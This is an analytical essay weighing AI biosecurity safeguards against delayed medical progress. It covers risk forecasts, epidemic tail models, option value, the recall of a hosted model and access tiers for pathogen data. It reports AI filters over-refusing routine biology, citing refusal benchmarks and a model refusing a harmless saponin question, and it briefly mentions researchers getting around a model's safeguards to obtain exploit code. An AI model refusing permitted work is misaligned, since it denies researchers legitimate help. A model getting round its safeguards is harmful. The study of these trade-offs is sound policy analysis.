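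Experts also considered a future in which AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and blocked attempts to get around safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimates that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a like-for-like drop of 0.85 percentage points. Its abstract puts the 0.4% next to 1.5%, which gives the impression of a 1.1-point drop, but those two numbers come from different scenarios.

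Limits on AI would produce only part of this drop, since the forecast combined them with mandatory DNA screening, and the published summary doesn't separate their effects. Screening may become law whatever AI developers do. In spring 2026, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the first serious bipartisan bill in Congress to require it.

The condition for the 1.5% estimate was soon met. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the median expert's answers implied that the risk was already 1.5%.

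Later forecasts don't bear this out. In the survey that Parry and colleagues, from the same institute, ran alongside the laboratory trial with novices, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had been out for months. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The two surveys used different groups of forecasters, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so small differences between the results are weak evidence of a change in opinion. The estimates for a more dangerous future are also fairly similar. The later group put the risk at 1.3% if half the people in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks.

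Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Estimates are much higher when questions use broader definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave weapons and cyberattacks a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical countermeasures. But they counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anybody.

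Forecasters disagree most about the most extreme outcomes, which matter most to the calculation. In a 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 0.85%, close to the superforecasters' 1%. But Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen wiping out humanity at 1%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

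### One restriction against one delayed drug

Suppose that the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic by the full 0.85 points. To turn this into lives, assume that the number of deaths follows a Pareto distribution between *L*, which is 100,000, and a ceiling *M* of 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. The average toll is then very close to

*L* × *k*/(1 − *k*) × [(*M*/*L*)¹⁻ᵏ − 1]

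The ceiling is 80,000 times the minimum. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is about 283 times the minimum, or 28 million deaths. With an exponent of 2, it is only twice the minimum.

Suppose the restrictions also delay by one year a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, the highest of the FDA's estimates for timolol. The last column of the table shows the break-even reduction in risk, at which the restrictions save as many lives as are lost because of the delay.

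| Tail exponent | Median epidemic | Average epidemic | Deaths avoided per year by a 0.85-point cut | Cut needed to save 10,000 lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths | 1,700 | 5 points |
| 1.1 | 190,000 deaths | 740,000 deaths | 6,300 | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 400,000 deaths | 28 million deaths | 240,000 | 0.035 points |

With an exponent of 2 or 1.1, more people die from the drug's delay than the safeguards save, and this would be true even if the safeguards eliminated the whole 1.25% risk. With an exponent of 0.5, the safeguards save 24 times as many lives as are lost to the delay. The forecasts and the drug are the same in every row, so the difference in results comes only from the tail.

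The result switches at an exponent of about 1. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 0.62 would put the safeguards' benefit at about 100,000 lives a year, but the standard error they report gives a rough 95% range for the exponent of 0.4 to 1.7. So 2,500 years of epidemic data can't establish whether the true exponent is above or below 1.

Several adjustments reduce the estimated benefit of the restrictions relative to the drug's. If limits on AI account for half of the 0.85 points and DNA screening for the rest, all the figures for deaths avoided fall by half. The 0.85 points also depend on the assumption that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, whereas only about 5% of the novices with chatbots in the 2025 trial completed its core tasks. Finally, the 10,000 lives include only Americans, while the epidemic deaths are worldwide. A fair comparison would count the drug's benefit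 to patients everywhere, which could be several times larger.

These corrections don't put the drug ahead if the exponent is 0.5, because even a tenth of the benefit would be 24,000 lives a year. But a low enough probability of an outbreak can. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the entire risk of a human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less. Eliminating a risk that small would save only about 1,400 lives a year, even with the fattest tail in the table.

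The assumed maximum death toll matters too, as Weitzman would have expected. Lowering it to 100 million would cut the benefit from 240,000 lives a year to about 27,000 if the exponent is 0.5, but would make almost no difference if the exponent is 2.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled epidemics that a single attacker or a very small group might cause. He multiplied the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the likely deaths. He concluded that if AI became good at coaching people through both laboratory work and planning, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Preventing all of that increase would save 12,000 lives a year, only slightly more than the delayed drug would have. But his 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000, so preventing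 the increase could save fewer lives than the drug or many more. His reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, gave a median estimate of 8,000 instead of 14,000.

An exponent of 0.5, combined with the 1.25% risk, implies a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 each year that a human-caused epidemic kills a tenth of humanity, or about 0.2% by 2050. Forecasts of a death toll that large from any cause are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance by 2050 at 4.2%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models gave a median of 8.5% in September 2026. Two months earlier, AI models had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. These forecasts include nuclear war and every other cause, so they don't reveal the true exponent for epidemics, but they do suggest that 0.5 is not too pessimistic.

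### Does a fat tail outweigh any benefit?

Medical benefits can be large enough to justify a risk even when billions of lives could be at stake. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the yearly chance of a major epidemic by one in a million would save an average of 28 lives a year. A modest new drug could easily save more, so a restriction that barely reduces the risk has little value.

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with a vast reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look good on average. Something has gone wrong if a sensible decision rule lets anyone exploit people by making an extreme enough claim.

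The epidemic example is much less extreme, because the death toll can't exceed 8 billion. With an exponent of 0.5, about 65% of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than a billion people. The safeguards would cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic by about 1 in 18,000. That is small but not absurdly so, since it is about half an American's yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident, a risk people wear seat belts to reduce. The main problem is that there is no record of epidemics that large to check the 1 in 18,000 figure against, whereas traffic deaths are easy to count.

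The problem gets worse for people who think human extinction would also be a loss to the generations who would never be born. They may count trillions of lives instead of 8 billion, and then even a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction could outweigh every drug ever made. This is a respectable moral view, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on the number of future people and on guesses about the chance of extinction, which differed a hundredfold between the experts and the superforecasters.

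The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong versions of the precautionary principle require people to avoid an activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Sunstein points out that avoiding the activity may also cause serious harm, so the principle, taken seriously, forbids every option. Drug lag is one of his examples. He thinks precaution seems to give clear guidance only because people concentrate on one vivid danger and overlook the rest. They also tend to react to how terrible an outcome would be, with little regard for how likely it is.

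Restricting AI in biology can have side effects of this kind. Researchers who meet too many refusals may move to open models, where no developer can spot a suspicious request. If the restriction slows work on vaccines, it could make a natural pandemic deadlier. Madhav and colleagues put deaths from natural pandemics at 2.5 million a year, which would make them by far the larger threat today. If slower progress raised that toll by a tenth, 250,000 more people would die each year, about as many as the safeguards save with an exponent of 0.5.

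Sunstein accepts special precautions against the worst catastrophes, provided that officials count the costs of those precautions and the dangers they create. This reasoning would support a narrow AI filter more readily than a broad one, because a narrow filter can block much of the dangerous help while disrupting less of the useful research.

Medical progress may also have a fat tail, since a few discoveries have saved far more lives than the rest. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Treatments for high blood pressure and stroke likewise account for most of Gieringer's total. An average drug is therefore a poor guide to the harm a restriction might do, which depends heavily on a small chance of delaying something like the smallpox vaccine.

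Suppose a treatment would save 10 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who die of cancer. If a restriction had a 2.4% chance each year of delaying that treatment by a year, the expected loss would be 240,000 lives, which would cancel the safeguards' benefit even with an exponent of 0.5.

The worst case for delayed medicine is less deadly, though. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so delaying a cure for every disease by one year could cause no more deaths than that, whereas the worst epidemic could kill billions. The gap narrows if a restriction delays progress for many years or prevents a discovery altogether. The 2.4% would also be hard for a narrow restriction to reach. A filter that blocks certain questions about dangerous pathogens is unlikely to delay a cancer treatment at all, but a rule that kept researchers from using general protein-design models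 might well do so.

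## Can a mistake be undone?

Weighing an epidemic against a delayed cure assumes that the decision to release or restrict is final, but regulators can often change their minds. Critics of the FDA think this is a reason to approve drugs sooner. They hold that a type 1 error (allowing something harmful) corrects itself, while a type 2 error (withholding something beneficial) does not. For AI in biology, a type 2 error tends to be easier to correct than a type 1 error.

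### How drug mistakes come to light

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on an advocacy site critical of the agency, argues that injuries from a bad drug lead to complaints, legal penalties and a medical review, while the delay of a good drug sets off no such response. The essay cites the economists Friedrich Hayek, Armen Alchian and Israel Kirzner, who thought an economic system was strong if it tended to correct its own errors. On this view, officials should be especially wary of rules that produce type 2 errors, such as delaying a good drug.

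One of the essay's examples is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which left a small number of people temporarily paralyzed. Doctors linked the paralysis to the vaccine, and the government stopped the vaccination campaign less than three months after it began.

Correcting that mistake meant noticing the harm, tracing it to the product and withdrawing the product. With drugs this can be slow, as it was with practolol, but it is nearly always possible. Correction doesn't help people who have already been hurt, so "self-correcting" only means that the harm stops growing.

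Each step is harder after an outbreak that an AI system helped to cause. Investigators might not be able to tell that someone had started it on purpose, let alone which tool had helped. If they did identify the tool and its weights were public, nobody could take back the copies. The disease would also keep spreading after a recall.

A mistaken refusal is easier to correct. The user knows at once that the system refused and can complain to the developer, who can loosen the filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and acknowledged three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that many users found the safeguards too broad. But some of the harm stays hidden, because the patients whom a refused researcher's work would have helped don't know what they missed.

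### Information that nobody can recall

Weights, data and methods are all information, and information is hard to take back. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists several of Bostrom's categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward something dangerous that is already public. Published model weights are much like a data hazard, because anyone who has the file can use it.

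A debated September 2025 paper shows why the categories matter. Researchers trained the DNA model Evo 2 further on about 15,000 known bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and then used it to write new bacteriophage genomes. Some of the new viruses worked in the laboratory, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the work impressive and "a little bit concerning" on a podcast by the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

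One paper showed that AI could design working genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors might use designed bacteriophages against infections that resist antibiotics, so the promise is considerable. The viruses themselves were no threat to people. The concern is the knowledge that AI can design a working viral genome at all, which is an idea hazard. If publication turned out to be a mistake, a journal could retract the paper, but readers would still know that the approach works.

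That doesn't make publishing it wrong. Other groups would probably have found the same thing soon, and people who build defenses also need to know what is possible. Secrecy would also leave officials and security experts even less informed, and Moulange complains in the same interview that they often haven't heard of the best evidence about AI and biology.

### What keeping a choice open is worth

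Economists now usually call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known quasi-option value, or more loosely option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that farmers could clear for crops. They know what the crops are worth but not the forest, because its plants may contain valuable genetic information. If they clear it now, they can't use a later discovery, but if they wait, they can still clear it next year. An analyst who only compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever ignores the option of waiting to learn more, and will be too ready to clear it.

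The same reasoning applies to an AI tool. Suppose a tool produces benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous and people still have it in period two, it causes a harm of 150 in that period.

| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it permanently | 10 | 10 − (10% × 150) = −5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn whether it is dangerous, and release it if it is safe | 0 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 9 |
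| Release it, learn whether it is dangerous, and recall it if it is | 10 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 19 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer knows no more in period two than in period one. Releasing the tool would be worth −5 on average, so the developer keeps holding it back and gets nothing.

Waiting and learning is worth 4 more than permanent release, which is the option value as the OECD measures it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, instead measure the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 9 here. They treat it as a tax on the irreversible choice. The tax reduces the value of permanent release from 5 to −4, which is worse than holding the tool back, so both measures favor waiting.

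The risk of an irreversible mistake is a reason to wait only if we can learn something by waiting. Suppose testing in period one would expose a dangerous tool only half the time. Waiting is then worth 2, less than the 5 from permanent release, because the developer loses a period of benefits and may still release a dangerous tool. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if tests catch a dangerous tool more than about 71% of the time. That standard is hard to meet in biology, because laboratory trials reveal little about the chance of an attack.

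Waiting can also be wrong when the danger is less likely. If the chance of harm is 5% instead of 10%, permanent release is worth 12.5 and waiting for perfect information is worth 9.5. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility is one drawback to weigh among others.

A release that the developer can recall is the best option, because it provides both the benefits of period one and the information. This result depends on the danger becoming apparent before the harm happens. If the first sign were the outbreak itself, a recall would come too late, and keeping the tool available for both periods would be worth only 5.

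Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. If people can learn about an AI tool only by releasing it, they learn nothing by waiting, and the case for some release is stronger. Developers can study uplift without releasing a model, but they need real users to find out how often a filter blocks harmless work. They could find this out by releasing a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers) to a tenth of its users. If this limited release also revealed any danger, it would be worth 1 in period one and 9 in period two, slightly more than waiting. Open weights can't be released this way, since one person with a copy can pass it to everyone else.

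The value of keeping options open may still be a small part of the whole calculation. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests that found uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, varying only the assumptions about the deadliest epidemics changed the estimated benefit of safeguards more than a hundredfold.

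### Recalling a hosted model

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a company can recall a hosted model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. The export controls of June 12 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

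The worry was about hacking, not biology. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own older models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the recall left that ability available in other models. Anthropic also says the technique didn't expose the more advanced hacking skills that set Fable's underlying model apart.

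On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned for users around the world on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

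The Fable recall was faster and more complete than any drug recall can be. Fable stopped working everywhere on the evening of the order, whereas a recalled drug may sit in bathroom cabinets for years. But the recall cut off hospitals and students along with any attackers. If Anthropic had already verified who its users were, it could have removed some and kept the rest.

Anthropic objected that if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. This is a reasonable complaint about how officials made the decision, but they were able to reverse that decision in less than three weeks.

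Even for a hosted model, recall can't take back answers that people have already received or disable stolen copies of the weights. It also works only if somebody is watching for trouble. Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable users' data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This reduces users' privacy, but it helps provide the information in the third row of the table.

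Anthropic also loosened a biology restriction on the same model. When Fable launched, the system blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. On August 7, about two months later, Anthropic announced a more precise filter that had cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had preferred a crude filter to holding the whole model back for weeks or months.

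However, most of the improvement was for everyday health questions and education. Fable still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. So the first errors the company corrected were not the ones most likely to delay a medicine, and the remaining refusals can be lifted only if someone decides to lift them.

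### Open weights

Once developers release a model's weights, they can't delete the copies people have downloaded, monitor how people use them, or add a better filter to them later. Further training can remove an open model's safeguards, as Chan and colleagues point out, and it can restore some of the abilities that developers tried to leave out, as it did with Evo 2.

Permanence also benefits honest users. Laboratories that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of an order that had nothing to do with biology, which can't happen to a laboratory with its own copy of an open model. Scientists can repeat an old experiment years later with exactly the same model. For most biological models, which pose little danger, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control. In the two-period example, permanent release likewise becomes the better choice when the chance of harm is low enough.

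Publishing weights is therefore most questionable when a model has new and dangerous abilities and its developer expects to know much more soon. The developer could keep both choices open by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming turns up.

### Graded access to pathogen data

The same problem arises earlier, with the data from which a model learns its abilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls on more dangerous data.

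| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| **1** | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access with a record of use |
| **2** | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks |
| **3** | How viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Approval of each use |
| **4** | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

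At the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs in a secure computing system that holds the data, and staff would check the results before anything left. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal from January 2026 that applies the same idea to the AI tools themselves, with access depending on how risky each tool is.

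The data proposal covers only newly created data, since restricting what is already public would achieve little. To keep refusals correctable, officials would have to classify data by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want this because the National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

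The plan's weakest point is its assumption that models need the restricted data to become dangerous. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this approach worked well enough. In that case, the controls could hinder researchers without preventing much.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, raises a different difficulty. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10, 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January nobody knew how serious this one would be, so a committee would have had to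 decide quickly with little evidence.

The genome alone would probably have fallen into level 1, where access is fairly easy. Studies of how mutations affected the virus's entry into cells would have faced stricter limits. A sensible rule would lift the restrictions automatically once a new virus was spreading among people, and require officials to justify keeping any of them. Publication can't be undone here either, but data on a virus that is already spreading probably add less danger than data on one that isn't.

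### Deaths from delay are permanent too

Critics can answer that the death of a patient waiting for a drug is as irreversible as a death in an epidemic. Sunstein makes the more general point in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves only forward. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he recommends paying to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, but warns that precautions against such harm can create risks of their own.

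This is true, and the two-period example already allows for it. Waiting gives up 10 units in period one, and nobody ever gets them back. Option value depends on whether the decision can be changed, not on treating some deaths as more final than others. A company that refuses a request this year can answer it next year, which limits later losses from the refusal, but it can't reverse a decision to publish weights.

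Some effects of a restriction may be as hard to reverse as publication. A research group that loses access to a tool may abandon a project and break up, and loosening the filter two years later won't bring the group back together. The OECD notes a similar problem with climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The length of a restriction therefore matters, since a two-month block on biology questions is much easier to make up for than a ten-year one.

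### What bought time is worth

Another reply is that dangerous abilities spread within months whatever one company does. If a rival publishes a similar model half a year later, the first company's restriction has only bought time. Suppose that once the ability is widely available, it leads to an average of *D* deaths a year. A restriction that keeps it out of reach for *m* months avoids

*D* × *m*/12 deaths

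With the earlier comparison's fat tail, *D* was about 240,000, so six months of protection would save 120,000 lives on average. With its thinnest tail, *D* was 1,700, and six months would save about 850. A six-month delay to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year would lead to 5,000 deaths. Temporary protection could therefore save far more lives than such a delay would lose, or fewer, depending again on the tail.

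A delay saves more lives if people use the time to prepare. Suppose that six extra months led governments to build countermeasures that cut the later death toll by 5% for ten years. That would save another *D*/2 lives, as many as the delay itself. This gain counts only if the work wouldn't have happened without the delay.

Cybersecurity provides an encouraging example. Before wider release of its Mythos model, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access, which they used to find and fix weak points in important systems. SecureBio considers this a success, but an improvised one that depended on a single company's good judgment.

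Biological threats are harder to counter than software flaws, which engineers can often fix in days. Even the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. SecureBio also points out that danger in biology is unlikely to appear at one clear threshold, so it may be difficult to tell when the time available to build defenses begins or ends.

Six months is too short to develop a new vaccine, but it could be enough to expand monitoring for unusual infections or sign contracts for protective equipment. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities once limited to state programs are reaching new actors, and it devotes more space to detection, attribution, response and recovery than to prevention.

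A restriction meant to gain time should end once an equally capable model is freely available, because it then protects hardly anyone but still gets in researchers' way. Anthropic has proposed scoring ways around its safeguards partly by how much more they let a user do than existing tools. Developers could apply the same test to their biology filters every few months and loosen any whose blocked answers people can easily get elsewhere.

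## What is lost when an AI tool is restricted in biology?

How long a restriction should last depends partly on how much harm it does while it is in place. Researchers who estimated that harm for medicines knew the benefit per patient, could count the patients affected, could look to another country where the drug was already sold, and had records of deaths from approving drugs both too early and too late. For AI in biology, the evidence is weaker on nearly every point.

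### Looking for the missing numbers

A drug waiting for approval is a finished product. By the time the FDA considered timolol for heart attack patients, a trial had shown how many deaths the drug prevented. Nobody has a figure like that for an AI model, because a model helps researchers rather than patients.

The available measurements come from the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, which is how many modern medicines work. Outside laboratories made the designs and found at least one working design for each of 14 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs succeeded, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The results are impressive, but nobody can convert them into a number of lives saved, and Anthropic calls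 a strong binder "just the first step" toward a usable drug.

The experiment gives a rough idea of what a restriction can withhold. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations, succeeded with 26.7% of its designs. Opus 4.8, which is generally available, succeeded with 22.6% under the same conditions. Opus 4.8 also found binders for TNF-alpha, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, while Mythos Preview found none. So a biologist with only Opus 4.8 would have lost fairly little on this task, if its filters allowed the request. The loss may be larger with Fable 5 and later models, which the experiment didn't cover.

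Other AI models can serve as the equivalent of Britain in the drug lag studies. An American in 1970 couldn't easily get a drug that was on sale only in Britain, but a biologist can take a refused question to another model within minutes. Constantinides and Quick (2026) tried this in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, with a question about finding infections by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample. Most of that DNA is usually human, so laboratories can use saponin, a soap-like plant chemical, to burst the human cells so that their DNA can be removed before sequencing. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how saponin works.

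Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick graded the open models' answers between 60% and 85%, and Opus 5's at 75%. One of the two best answers, from a DeepSeek model, cost five cents and took less than four minutes. This was one question with one judge, but it shows that a refusal can be only a minor setback for a researcher who knows where else to ask.

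Biologists and attackers can both turn to other models, so a restriction matters much to either group only if the restricted model is clearly better than the freely available ones. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. If that is right, the filter also keeps something valuable from biologists.

Developers can count refusals, but they can't trace a refusal to the patients it affected or count the attacks that refusals prevented. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one user had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify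 the chikungunya virus. The users had hidden their location or the purpose of their work, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant any harm, even with access to the logs. Some of the blocks may have prevented attacks, and others may have stopped harmless research.

### How a lost year reaches patients

AI has mostly sped up the early part of the 10 to 15 years between a drug's discovery and its arrival on the market. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. Peter Coveney, a chemist at University College London, told Scientific Computing World that in some cases AI might cut the total from ten years to nine. The later stages are slow partly by design. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist quoted by Fortune (2025), describes drug development as deliberately bottlenecked to ensure drugs are safe and effective.

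A year lost in discovery may therefore shrink before it reaches patients. Let *d* be the number of months that a tool would have saved and *r* the number that researchers recover by using another tool. Let *w* be the number of months that the drug, had it been ready sooner, would have spent waiting for money, trial sites or a factory. The delay to patients is then

*d* − *r* − *w*

or zero if the result is negative. Here are some invented examples for a tool that would have saved a year.

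| Situation | Months saved (*d*) | Recovered with another tool (*r*) | Waiting later on (*w*) | Delay to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No substitute, no waiting** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| **No substitute, wait for trial sites** | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 months |
| **Good substitute, no waiting** | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 months |
| **Good substitute, wait for trial sites** | 12 | 9 | 8 | None |

Most drug projects fail, so the average loss from delaying a project is much smaller than the loss from delaying a drug that works.

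If trials are the main bottleneck, a filter on discovery tools delays patients less, which weakens the case of anyone who blames both the FDA and AI filters for slow medical progress. An anonymous biologist's guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, attacks Fable 5's filters as a threat to research that could save millions of lives, but also argues that no amount of intelligence can replace slow experiments on living things. The second point is a good reply to people who expect AI to cure everything quickly, but it also means that withholding a capable model does less harm.

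If trials were faster, AI restrictions would do more harm, because later waiting would absorb less of the time lost in discovery. The harm would also differ between diseases, with a year lost in discovery most likely to delay treatment by a full year where trials are quick. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* predicts that if AI produces better drug candidates while trials stay slow, investment will move towards fields such as cancer, where trials give quick answers, and away from aging, where they can take decades.

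### One tool, many projects

The loss could also be much larger than the loss from a delayed drug, because a restriction on one AI model can affect thousands of projects. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in just under four weeks, an internal research model made more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times as fast on average. Any laboratory that uses those programs can benefit.

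Suppose that 1,000 new drug projects a year could use a restricted tool, that each has a 5% chance of reaching patients, and that a successful drug saves 500 lives a year. If the restriction delays every successful drug by a full year, then each year that it lasts leads to

1,000 × 5% × 500 = 25,000 deaths

If substitutes and later waiting offset 90% of the delay, the figure falls to 2,500. For comparison, the safeguards in the earlier break-even calculation saved between 1,700 and 240,000 lives a year, depending on how fat the tail was. A filter narrow enough to affect only 20 of the projects would lead to at most 500 deaths.

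These inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats the projects as independent. If AI sped up discovery everywhere, the extra drug candidates would compete for the same trial sites and wait longer, so the losses from a restriction would grow more slowly than the number of projects.

People can sometimes still use what a restricted model produces. The public had no access to the internal model that sped up the biology programs, but Anthropic published the improved code for anyone to use.

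### Two tests of the filters

Two groups published tests of AI refusals in biology in July 2026. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use other software along the way. Experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task asked for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might want. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein, and only the attached file showed that the protein was a toxin.

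The team tested 16 set-ups, each pairing a model with the software that runs it, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Almost every set-up refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

Most of the refusals came from filters that screen requests before the model works on them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Set-ups that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology.

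The test was hard for any filter that relies on wording, because many of the routine tasks contained alarming terms and the experts had hidden the hazards in data files. The results therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary biologist is refused, and they don't show how well the filters block openly dangerous requests. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Most of them work at American Wetware or LatchBio, and the tests ran on LatchBio's platform. Companies that want AI agents to do more biotechnology research have an interest in looser filters.

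*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found much less unnecessary refusal. It tested 52 models on 144 harmless questions they were supposed to answer and 398 risky ones they were supposed to refuse, at least from the general public. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the risky questions but answering only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused bordered on dangerous topics.

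SecureBio, which produced BioTIER, works to prevent biological catastrophes, so it has an interest in stronger safeguards. Several AI companies helped fund the work. The team says its funders had no role in the design or analysis.

Task length explains part of the gap between the two results. BioTIER's models answered one question at a time, whereas a single refusal can stop an agent partway through a long job. If each step had an independent 2% chance of refusal, a 20-step job would fail about a third of the time.

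BioTIER is also less informative about professional scientists than about students. Of the 398 questions that models were supposed to refuse, 149 concern research that could be misused but that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to ask about. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct even if the person asking is a virologist with a good reason.

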